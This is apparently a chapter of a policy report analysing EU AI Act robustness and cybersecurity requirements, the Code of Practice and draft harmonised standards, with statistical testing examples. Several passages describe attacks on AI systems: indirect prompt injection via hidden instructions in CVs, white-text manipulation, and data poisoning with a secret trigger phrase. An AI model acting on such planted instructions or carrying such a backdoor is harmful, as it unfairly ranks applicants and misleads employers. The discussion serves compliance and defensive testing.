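Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate period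 for most evaluations. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already found safe or a search finds nobody qualified.

The Code goes beyond a duty to test, because the developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But the developer defines the criteria for acceptable risk, usually as measurable levels of capability, and applies them with a safety margin. It also makes the first judgement on whether the model meets them, which it must explain in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models. High-risk providers similarly choose their own test thresholds under Article 9.

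None of this tells the screening company much about manipulated CVs. The Code names four risks that every developer must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A model could satisfy the developer's criteria on all four and still put any CV with hidden text at the top of the list.

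Even the word "cybersecurity" has different meanings in the Code and in Article 15(5). The Code's security commitment concerns theft of the model and unauthorised access or release. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, presumably because there is little point in stealing it. The Code treats jailbreaks as a safety matter, whereas Article 15(5) includes misleading inputs under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues read the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 more broadly than the Code does, as including the attacks listed in Article 15. Meeting the Code's security commitment would therefore show little about a model's resistance to misleading inputs.

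The Code does not fully separate the model from the system either. The chapter applies only to models, but one of its recitals says that assessments should consider, as far as foreseeable, the system architecture and other software around the model. Evaluators must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use, including any tools it will have. A language model that can only answer questions poses different risks from the same model with access to a company's email.

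### Building on someone else's model

The screening company remains responsible for the language model it bought. It might also fine-tune the model, training it further on its own CVs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does this takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases. Those duties usually stay with the developer, but the developer tested the model before the fine-tuning, so the screening company can't rely on those results for the version it sells.

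Two provisions oblige developers to help the companies that build on their models. Under one of them, Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must give these companies documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations that is good enough for them to meet their own obligations (European Commission, *Article 53*). Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 25(4), on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, covers suppliers more generally and requires a written agreement on the information and help that a high-risk provider needs from them. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things suppliers provide. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers. Free and open-source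 components are exempt from Article 25(4), but general-purpose models are not, even if open source. The maker of a free language model may thus be exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53 but still need a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses its model. It is hard to see how that would work when anyone can download the model without telling its maker.

The article does not specify what information is "necessary". Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a list for Article 15. It includes:

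- the component's average performance, and how much this varies between inputs and over time
- events that could make performance worse
- how the supplier tested the component, and how widely
- possible faults and vulnerabilities, and the safeguards against them
- updates and patches

The screening company may find it most useful to know how the model's performance varies between inputs, because a model that does well on average may do much worse on CVs in Hungarian.

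Suppliers have reasons to withhold some of this information. Details of a vulnerability could help an attacker, and performance data can be commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party instead, although he acknowledges that Article 25(4) does not currently provide a legal basis for this. He also argues that a supplier may refuse requests that go beyond what a specific obligation requires.

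A different rule applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. An employer who sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. Article 25(2) requires the chatbot's original provider to cooperate. Since the 2026 amendment, this expressly includes supplying, where relevant, technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and the employer would then have to meet its duties without any right to the original provider's help.

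Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use under that paragraph too, unless they knew of the use and accepted it. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, because a supplier may not know where its product ends up. Still, both limits would suit large technology companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the series in which his paper appeared. He takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

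The contract can be a problem even when every company is willing to cooperate. The screening company might buy a ready-made assistant that runs on another firm's language model. It then has no contract with the model's developer and may not know who that is. Schnurr recommends passing the information along through each contract in the chain, but Article 25(4) mentions only the agreement between supplier and high-risk provider. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to widen these information gaps, and doubt that disclosure duties can solve the problem when responsibility is spread over so many companies.

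The screening company can still test the finished system without the supplier's help. It can submit manipulated CVs, adapt them to the filter and count how many reach the top 5. The results are the most direct evidence of whether the system complies, and Schnurr agrees that providers can in principle measure performance this way.

Such testing has limits, however. If someone poisoned the training data so that the model favours any CV containing a certain rare phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase will almost certainly miss the flaw. The developer, who can inspect the training data, has a better chance of finding it. If the company uses the model over the internet, it typically can't see the developer's logs, which makes an attack harder to reconstruct. The developer may also update the model at any time. The company's earlier test results would then no longer apply to the system it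 sells, so its contract should require the developer to announce updates early enough for the company to repeat the tests.

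## What do the European standards ask providers to test and document?

Article 15 doesn't specify how hard the maker of the CV-ranking tool must try to fool it, how many successful attempts are too many, or what to document. The legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are writing in a joint committee, JTC 21.

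A finished European standard has a number beginning with EN, and a draft has one beginning with prEN. Four matter most here.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, sent out for public comment in May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Draft, sent out for public comment in May |
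| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15(4) | Project registered in August |

### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the old request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline by more than ten months, even for the first standard.

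The new request covers ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects. It is inconsistent on whether the standards should specify results or processes. A recital describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but an annex calls for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications of safety and performance requirements. The two passages are compatible if a standard may prescribe a process that leads to good performance, a reading that gives the drafters a lot of freedom. The annex limits that freedom somewhat by also requiring test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, so a standard that only required providers to hold and record meetings would not satisfy the request.

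The Commission's request to the drafters is much more detailed on accuracy than on robustness. The standards must make providers choose, declare and reliably measure their accuracy metrics. Where justified, the standards must also establish metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of system. For robustness, they must only cover everything in Article 15(4). For cybersecurity, they must cover everything in Article 15(5) and take account of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission did not ask the drafters to define levels for either robustness or cybersecurity.

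The request allows specifications for particular sectors, so a standard for recruitment tools could in principle set a maximum failure rate for manipulated CVs.

The request also defines the "state of the art" that the standards must reflect. It means technical capability accepted as good practice, which need not include experimental research. This supports the modest reading of Article 8, under which a provider doesn't have to match the best laboratory result. It also means the standards will lag behind attackers, who can use a new technique as soon as it is published.

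### Quality management: EN 18286

EN 18286 applies to every sector and specifies how a provider should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

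The standard puts Article 17 into practice. Under that article, a provider must document, among other things, which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. The article sets no minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate. The maker of the ranking tool could have a written procedure for testing it every January with ten manipulated CVs, and staff who follow that procedure exactly. An auditor of the quality system could confirm all of this without learning whether the tool resists manipulation.

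EN 18286 is therefore a process standard, and following it creates no presumption that a system meets Article 15. It still affects the evidence for Article 15, because the request includes no separate standard for technical documentation and CEN and CENELEC have to cover documentation in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. Where harmonised standards don't cover a requirement, Article 17 also requires a provider to write down how it will comply. There is no harmonised standard for robustness yet, so the lift maker would have to describe its own method.

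Some providers are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The European Commission says in its general FAQ on standards that it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality system that the Act requires.

### Risk management: prEN 18228

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closer to addressing what level is good enough. It requires the provider to identify hazards, estimate the risks, test the system, reduce the risks and evaluate what remains. The provider must also keep a risk management file and continue to collect information after the sale. The provider must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

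This is normal for the field. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, leaves acceptable levels of risk to the manufacturer in almost the same words. A standard that covers AI for lifts, CVs and medical scans could hardly set one failure rate for all of them.

The lift maker will find it easier to set criteria than the maker of the ranking tool. There are accident statistics for lift doors, and most people would agree on which injuries are serious. It is harder to say whether it is worse for a qualified applicant to lose an interview to a cheat or for an overzealous filter to reject an honest applicant. The draft's annex on fundamental rights gives guidance on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with those rights, but the annex is informative, so it contains advice rather than requirements.

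As a result, two companies could sell similar ranking tools, and both might follow the standard even if one accepts hidden text succeeding one time in a thousand and the other accepts one time in twenty. The second company would have to justify its criterion, and providers must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. If most rivals achieve one in a thousand, one in twenty will be hard to defend. But an authority may not know what rivals achieve if they don't publish their figures.

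The risk draft is mainly a process standard, but the process must produce a criterion. Once the criterion is in the risk file, an authority can check whether the system meets it.

### Cybersecurity: prEN 18282 step by step

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity Specifications for AI Systems* (2026), or prEN 18282, is the draft standard for Article 15(5) and the one most relevant to adversarial examples. The free sample contains the contents page, introduction, scope and many of the definitions, but not the detailed requirements in clauses 5 to 12.

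The headings show the order of the work. The answers in the last column of the table are invented examples of what the maker of the ranking tool might write.

| Clause | What the provider works out | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Circumstances | How the system operates and which assets need protection | Strangers upload files. The model and the ranking need protection. |
| 7. Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses specific to AI | A CV's score rises if it repeats the job advertisement. |
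| 8. Threats | Attacks that could use the weaknesses | Applicants hide text that recruiters can't see. |
| 9. Risks | Which risks are relevant and which are acceptable | Cheating is likely, and a good applicant may lose an interview. |
| 10. Measures | How to deal with each type of attack | Compare the text in the file with the text on the page. |
| 11. Testing | Whether the measures work | Submit 3,000 manipulated CVs and count the successes. |
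| 12. Documentation | What to record about each of these steps | A file that connects each risk to a measure and a test. |

Clause 5 sets up the framework and includes a subclause on "required outcomes". Clauses 7 and 8 each have a subclause that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures. An inspector can use these links to trace a successful attack back to the risk that the provider missed or underestimated.

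Clause 10 follows the Act closely. Article 15(5) lists five kinds of attack or weakness:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with a component that another party has already trained
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets such as personal data from the training set
- model flaws

For each of these, the draft has separate headings for the Act's five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. For the ranking tool, this might mean that a recruiter reads every CV in the top 5 before inviting anyone.

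The draft also covers threats that the Act does not name. Its definition of data poisoning includes attacks on data that the system looks up during use, whereas the Act refers to training data. It defines *indirect prompt injection* as hiding instructions in material that the system will later process, such as a line in a CV telling the model to rank the applicant first. A separate subclause on threats to generative AI, including large language models, is only about a page long, which is short for a technology that many providers now build on. Most of the attacks that the Act lists get two or three pages, some of which will also apply to language models.

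The draft's definition of an adversarial example requires a *small* change to a typical input, while the Act's description covers any input designed to make the model err. An applicant who pastes a whole job advertisement into her CV makes a large change. This still fits the draft's broad definition of model evasion, an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. Clause 10.3 covers both adversarial examples and model evasion, so it probably covers her attack. But a provider who tested only for small changes, because the definition of an adversarial example mentions nothing else, would miss it.

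The draft's wording matters more in its definition of cybersecurity as the "activities necessary" to make an AI system resilient. The draft cites recital 76 of the Act as its source, but "activities" comes from the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, not from Article 15(5). The definition gives a provider a weak argument that it has done its part once it has carried out the activities. The argument is weak because, if the system is still easy to fool, the activities were not enough to make it resilient.

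### Adversarial testing

Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, in which the provider attacks its own system. It has subclauses on general requirements, identifying the relevant attacks, designing and carrying out the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

The assumptions about the attacker can change the result more than any other choice. In the invented three-layer example, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 24% once applicants adapted to the filter. A provider allowed to assume that attackers don't know about the filter could truthfully report the lower figure. If the clause requires tests with attackers who know the defence, it does more for Article 15(5) than extensive documentation rules. If it only requires the provider to state its assumptions, an assessor can at least see that the 1.5% figure depends on applicants not knowing about the filter.

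Other subclauses cover tests for poisoning, leaks of confidential information, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. They also cover red-team tests, in which people attack the system much as real opponents would. Another subclause sets out "life cycle triggers", which presumably determine when a provider has to test again. For the screening company, an update to the language model it bought should be an obvious trigger.

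prEN 18282 devotes little space to testing. The tests in clause 11 take up about three pages, as do the documentation requirements in clause 12, while the measures in clause 10 take up about twelve. Adversarial testing fills roughly one page, which is enough to list duties but not to set out a detailed test procedure. The standard also has no normative references, which are references to other standards that a user must follow, so it doesn't require any outside test method, such as the mathematical proofs that ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses to assess neural networks.

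### Objective criteria without numbers

According to its scope, the draft "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. These criteria could clarify what "appropriate level" means, but there are three reasons to doubt that the draft contains numerical limits.

First, a criterion can be objective without a number. For example, two inspectors should agree on whether the provider tested the tool with its filter switched on. Second, the criteria concern individual solutions, so a filter may achieve its own goal while the system as a whole remains easy to fool in another way. Third, the subclause on acceptance criteria, 11.9, shares a single page with four other headings, so a table of maximum failure rates for different attacks and uses would not fit.

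Prescribed limits would also fit poorly with the rest of the scheme. The cybersecurity draft's results go into the provider's overall risk management rather than a separate system, and prEN 18228 requires the provider to set the criteria there. So the provider almost certainly sets the level, even when it follows both standards.

Even a criterion that the provider chooses needs more than a failure rate to be verifiable. Suppose the ranking tool's maker accepts a success rate of one in a thousand for manipulated CVs. It submits 100 of them and none gets through. If the true success rate is p and each attempt is independent, the chance of no successes in 100 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 3%, so the test can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate almost thirty times the maker's limit. To rule out anything above one in a thousand, the maker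 needs about 3,000 attempts without a single success. Even that result would only cover attacks like the ones in the test, and applicants may use better tricks than those the maker collected.

A useful acceptance criterion would therefore specify the acceptable failure rate, the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge before testing starts. A standard could require all three without setting the values itself, and this would make it much harder for a weak system to pass.

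The structure of prEN 18282 suggests that it combines process duties with requirements for how the system behaves. Clauses 6 to 9 and clause 12 are clearly about process, since they require the provider to identify, assess and record things. The required outcomes, tests and acceptance criteria concern the system's behavior. But the provider apparently chooses the threshold, so an authority can more easily show that a system misses the provider's target than that the target was too low.

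### When a technique is out of reach

The draft's introduction lists four principles for interpreting it. Principle 4, which is consistent with Article 15, states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

Principle 3 lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. The screening company may need this option if it uses a closed language model over the internet, because it can't inspect the training data for signs of poisoning. It could instead test the model for suspicious behaviour and demand assurances from the developer, then explain why that was the best it could do.

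Such a rule makes sense because defences mature at different speeds, and a standard that prescribed one defence for every kind of model would soon be out of date or impossible to follow. But "reasonably attainable" seems to leave room for cost, whereas Article 9(5) of the Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The screening company also made the inspection impossible itself by choosing a closed model when open ones were available, and the wording of Principle 3 does not exclude that case.

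Principle 3 has somewhat less force because it appears in the introduction. By convention, the introduction to a standard contains no requirements, so an assessor might not accept a provider's use of the principle to avoid a requirement in clause 10. However, the draft instructs users to apply the whole document in accordance with the principles. CEN and CENELEC could remove the doubt by moving the rule into the main text and requiring the alternative to achieve the same outcome.

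### What the cybersecurity draft leaves out

The Commission asked for standards that cover all of Article 15(5), but prEN 18282 covers only cybersecurity specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and established practice. The draft therefore doesn't deal with stolen passwords. But someone who uses an administrator's stolen password to move a friend to the top of a ranking has altered the system's output, so the Act's general requirement of resilience applies.

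This division of labour is sensible, since good standards for passwords and servers already exist. But a provider who follows only prEN 18282 will not get a presumption of conformity for the whole of Article 15(5). Annex ZA of the draft sets out how the standard's clauses relate to the Act. Under the Commission's request, such an annex must also identify any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out, so a provider should read it before relying on the rest of the standard.

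The boundary between conventional and AI-specific cybersecurity is unclear. The draft defines conventional cybersecurity as cybersecurity that isn't specific to AI, which doesn't help classify difficult cases. For example, white text fails Nolte and colleagues' test for a weakness specific to AI but fits the draft's definition of model evasion.

### From draft to presumption

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. Normally the committee then revises the text and the members hold a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten this process for AI standards, calling the measure exceptional and temporary. If a draft passes the enquiry vote and they skip the formal vote, they address the comments in the next version of the standard, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*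 (2025).

As of October 2026, prEN 18282 was still in development, and it is not clear whether the enquiry had produced a positive vote. If the draft takes the short route, a comment that clause 11.9 is too vague may not change the first edition, even if most of the committee agrees. Providers would get a standard sooner, but it would have known faults.

The main remaining check is the European Commission, which sends officials to observe the committee's meetings and reviews the content of each finished standard before citing it. The presumption of conformity can apply to parts of a standard, so the Commission can accept only parts of prEN 18282.

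Outsiders have had trouble following this work. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules and that the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. But two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards in March 2024. That judgment helps outsiders see finished standards, but their comments are most useful while the text is still a draft.

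EN 18286 gives a rough idea of the timing. Its enquiry was about to start in late October 2025, and the standard took effect almost a year later. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be ready in the first half or middle of 2027, some months before the rules for the ranking tool start to apply on 2 December. The robustness standard is much further behind.

### What happened to the robustness standard

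JTC 21 originally planned one "AI trustworthiness framework" to answer five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed project that supports standards experts, issued a call, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, for specialists in those subjects to join the work. By May 2025 the framework had a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, described "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields. A Serbian comment period on Part 2 closed on 6 January 2026, according to the national standards institute, ISS.

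The plan had changed by May 2026, when Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry as a draft on logging alone. The risk management draft from the same month still used Part 1's old title, which included transparency and human oversight. A July list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), gave Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. Both topics returned on 4 August 2026, when DIN recorded the start of Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness.

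DIN still lists a draft of Part 2 under the old name, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary describes requirements for transparency. The draft probably would not help a lift maker learn how to test an obstacle detector.

In these project entries, CEN and CENELEC do not explain the split. The new Parts 1 to 5 cover the third to seventh subjects on the Commission's list in the same order, which makes it easier to show which standard answers which request. The split also lets the committee send out the logging rules without waiting for agreement on robustness. Either would be a sensible reason, and the second would suggest that robustness was delaying the other parts.

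DIN's entry for Part 5 lists no draft, and Part 5 was registered eleven months after the Commission's deadline for the finished standard. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did to get from enquiry to citation, a draft would have to go out for enquiry by about the end of 2026 for the standard to be ready when the rules start to apply to the ranking tool. The lift maker has until August 2028. The Commission will presumably have to extend or replace its request, which expires on 28 February 2027.

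It is too early to classify Part 5 as a process or performance standard. The earlier plan suggests general requirements that each provider adapts to its own product. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the sister standard on accuracy as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. If Part 5 follows the same pattern, it could require the lift maker to test for dirty lenses and failed sensors, but it is unlikely to set a maximum failure rate for lift doors.

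### Benchmarks and measurement methods

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods but sets no deadline, and a failure to encourage them would be hard to prove.

The standardisation request does not carry out this task. It refers to every paragraph of Article 15 except paragraph 2, though it does call for accuracy metrics. The Commission also funds some of the expertise needed for measurement work. According to the European Commission, StandICT.eu has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, but this funding covers digital technology in general.

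Several standards under development could still serve the purpose of paragraph 2. Portail Qualité lists prEN 18281, on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, and an international counterpart for systems that process language. The first could help the lift maker measure how often its detector recognises a person, and the second might help the maker of the ranking tool. Both concern accuracy, but the lift maker would also need a method for measuring how far performance falls when conditions change. An accuracy score from clean pictures of office lobbies is weak evidence of how the detector will perform in a hospital lift with a scratched camera. The third part of the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which covers statistical methods, comes closest to meeting that need.

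## How is robustness to changed conditions and faults measured?

The ISO/IEC 24029 series defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under "any circumstances", which nobody can test. Someone testing a lift's obstacle detector, for example, first has to decide which aspect of its performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Nobody can check a provider's claim that a system is robust until the provider has made both decisions.

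Which aspect of performance should stay stable depends mainly on the use. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children with software that spots shoplifters. The filter should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms as long as the software catches most thieves. The lift maker may accept them too, because a door that waits for a shadow does less harm than one that closes on a child. The lift maker's main measure should therefore be *sensitivity*, here the share of people in the doorway that the detector finds.

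The system's use, its data and the type of model also affect which changes are likely. A hospital lift will carry beds, and its camera will get dirty. Images can be affected by blur, noise or bad weather, while text can contain typos, unusual words or a different style. The maker of the CV-ranking tool therefore needs different tests from the lift maker. Models also have different weak points. For example, batch normalisation, which rescales the data passing between a network's layers, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

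Similar systems can be tested in very different ways. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a kidney cancer classifier with six methods, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. The two uses probably don't call for such different tests. Laboratories stain and scan tissue in different ways, so a kidney cancer classifier that withstood all six attacks could still fail at another hospital. Under Article 15, its provider would have to consider both attacks and differences between hospitals.

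### Three measures in the draft international standard

Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for neural networks, describes how to run such tests. ISO (2025) released this version for comment in December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. ISO's project page lists no later stage, so the text may still change. The final version would not by itself create a presumption of conformity, but providers may well use it because work on the European robustness standard only began in August.

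The simplest measure in the draft is the *performance drop*. The tester measures performance under the intended conditions and under changed ones, and subtracts:

drop = performance in usual conditions − performance in changed conditions

The system passes if its score drops by less than a set threshold between the original data and the changed data. The two sets of data can come from different sources, but the main difference between them must be the change under test. If a new scanner's images also come from sicker patients, the drop could reflect both the scanner and the patients. The provider also needs a minimum score, because a classifier that finds no tumours on either scanner has a drop of zero.

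If the tester understands a change well enough to create it artificially, the draft offers a more direct test. The tester alters each input and checks whether the output still behaves as it should:

failure rate = failed tests ÷ all tests

For example, the tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typos and count how often the output changes. The system passes if the rate is below a threshold. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes a similar test in its *Robustness guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide for providers. Its example is a system that detects false complaints and should not reject a true one because of one keyword. The tester randomly changes 5% of the words in each complaint and studies how the system responds.

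Such tests take little effort because they often need no correct answers, only a rule for how the output may change. But a stable output can still be wrong, and some altered inputs should produce a different output. If a random change removes the word "not" from a complaint, the classification should perhaps change too, so somebody has to check that the altered texts still mean the same.

Some failures are too rare to turn up in an ordinary test set. For these, the draft describes ways to estimate a probability of failure:

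p = P(the output breaks the stated rule, when conditions vary at random within a stated range)

The system passes if p is below a critical value. If p is about one in a million, ordinary simulation needs millions of runs to find a handful of failures. *Multi-level splitting* reduces the work by dividing the rare event into a series of more common ones:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose the lift's detector gives each image a score for how likely it is to show a person. The tester simulates many conditions and keeps the 10% with the lowest scores. The tester then generates more conditions at least as bad as those, keeps the worst 10% again, and continues until the detector misses the person. If that takes six steps, p is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulated conditions match real ones. If the tester assumes a slightly dusty lens and the hospital never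 cleans it, the lift will fail more often than estimated.

The draft sets no thresholds for these measures. It requires the organisation to set them before the assessment, based on the task, the use and existing good practice, and to justify them in the documentation. An organisation that doesn't set them at the outset must set them during development, after considering the model's baseline performance. This is practical, since it is hard to choose a sensible threshold before the model exists, but it also lets the organisation choose one that it already expects its model to meet.

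### How much a test can establish

Suppose a hospital's image classifier is right on 94% of 500 images from its usual scanner and on 88% of 500 different images from a new one. The drop is 6 points. Another sample of patients would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error of the drop indicates how different:

√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. If the provider's limit is 5 points, the test can't show whether the classifier meets it. To narrow the interval to one point in each direction, the provider would need about 6,200 images from each scanner.

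The draft's pass rule does not account for this uncertainty, because it compares the measured drop with the threshold regardless of test size. If the true drop is 6 points, a test with 500 images per scanner will still give a result below 5 points about 29% of the time. With 100 images per scanner, that rises to about 40%. A provider whose system's true drop exceeds the threshold therefore has a better chance of passing if it runs a smaller test. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be below the threshold. With 500 images per scanner, the measured drop would then have to be under about 2 points.

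Testing both scanners on the same patients usually gives a more precise answer. Suppose 500 patients went through both scanners, and the classifier was right only on the old scanner's image for 40 of them and only on the new scanner's image for 10. The drop would again be 6 points, but the interval would shrink to about 3.3 to 8.7 points, which still isn't enough to settle the question. Doctors can't X-ray people twice just to test software, though a laboratory can easily scan the same tissue slide on two machines.

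If a system completes n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the calculation behind the ranking tool's 3,000 manipulated CVs. It requires trials that are independent and resemble actual use. The lift maker could collect 3,000 video frames in two minutes, but if they all show the same three people in the same lobby, they count as little more than three trials.

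The rule gives no assurance against an attacker, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. Suppose the lift's detector misses people who wear a certain jacket, and one passenger in 100,000 wears one. A test with 3,000 random passengers would have a 97% chance of missing the problem. Someone who discovered the flaw could wear the jacket and fool the detector every time. Resistance to attacks therefore needs separate tests, in which the tester searches for inputs that make the system fail.

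### Faults and handing over to a person

The same failure rate can measure robustness to faults. The lift maker can cover the lens, unplug the camera or delay the signal to the door motor, and count how often the doors still stop safely. The draft standard requires testing each disturbance separately, where possible, and testing meaningful combinations. Ten disturbances make 45 pairs, so the provider has to choose which pairs are plausible. For example, a dirty lens and poor lighting often occur together in an old building.

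Some faults arise when a company installs the model. To run the detector on a cheap chip in the lift, the maker may have to store the model's numbers with fewer digits, which can change its outputs. The draft recommends checking that the installed model still meets the thresholds. AESIA gives a different example, in which a system that recommends employees for promotion may lack some people's records because a data source failed. Its designers have it flag employees whose records contain less information than average, so that staff can complete them before anyone loses a promotion.

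As in that example, a system can be robust because a person takes over when something goes wrong. Both the draft standard and Article 15(4) accept organisational measures of this kind. The tester may then measure whether the system detects unusual inputs and hands them to a person, rather than whether it handles them correctly.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 12% of the images from the new scanner, and a warning function flags three-quarters of those images for a radiologist. Only 3% of all images are then wrong and unflagged. If the function also flags a tenth of the images that the classifier gets right, the radiologist has to read almost 18% of all images, and the hospital may not have enough radiologists for that. Testing the warning function alone would not reveal this problem or show whether the radiologist reads the flagged images correctly.

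### When hospitals change equipment

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested commercial breast-screening software on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. The software carries the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, and scores each mammogram for suspicion of cancer. The researchers first applied one score threshold to all three types of machine, then chose a separate threshold for each. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the software does not flag, and balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

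| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity with own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 83.7% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 80.5% | 77.1% |

With the common threshold, the software flagged 23 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. Sensitivity was 25 points lower than on the Siemens machine, but balanced accuracy was only 3 points lower because the software also raised fewer false alarms. A provider who had chosen to measure robustness by balanced accuracy, with a maximum drop of 5 points, would have passed despite the missed cancers.

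The study also shows that a large test can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. It included 5,764 mammograms from the Philips machine, but only the 35 cancers count towards sensitivity. The same calculation as for the hospital classifier gives an interval of roughly 8 to 42 points for the drop in sensitivity from Siemens to Philips. The drop is very probably real, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether it is tolerable or disastrous.

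A separate threshold recovered part of the loss, but even the 77.1% may be optimistic because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms. They suspect that the software was trained on too few images from the Philips machine, though they could not rule out other causes, such as differences in image processing. Their simulation also tested the software alone, without its main safeguard, the radiologists its maker intends it to assist.

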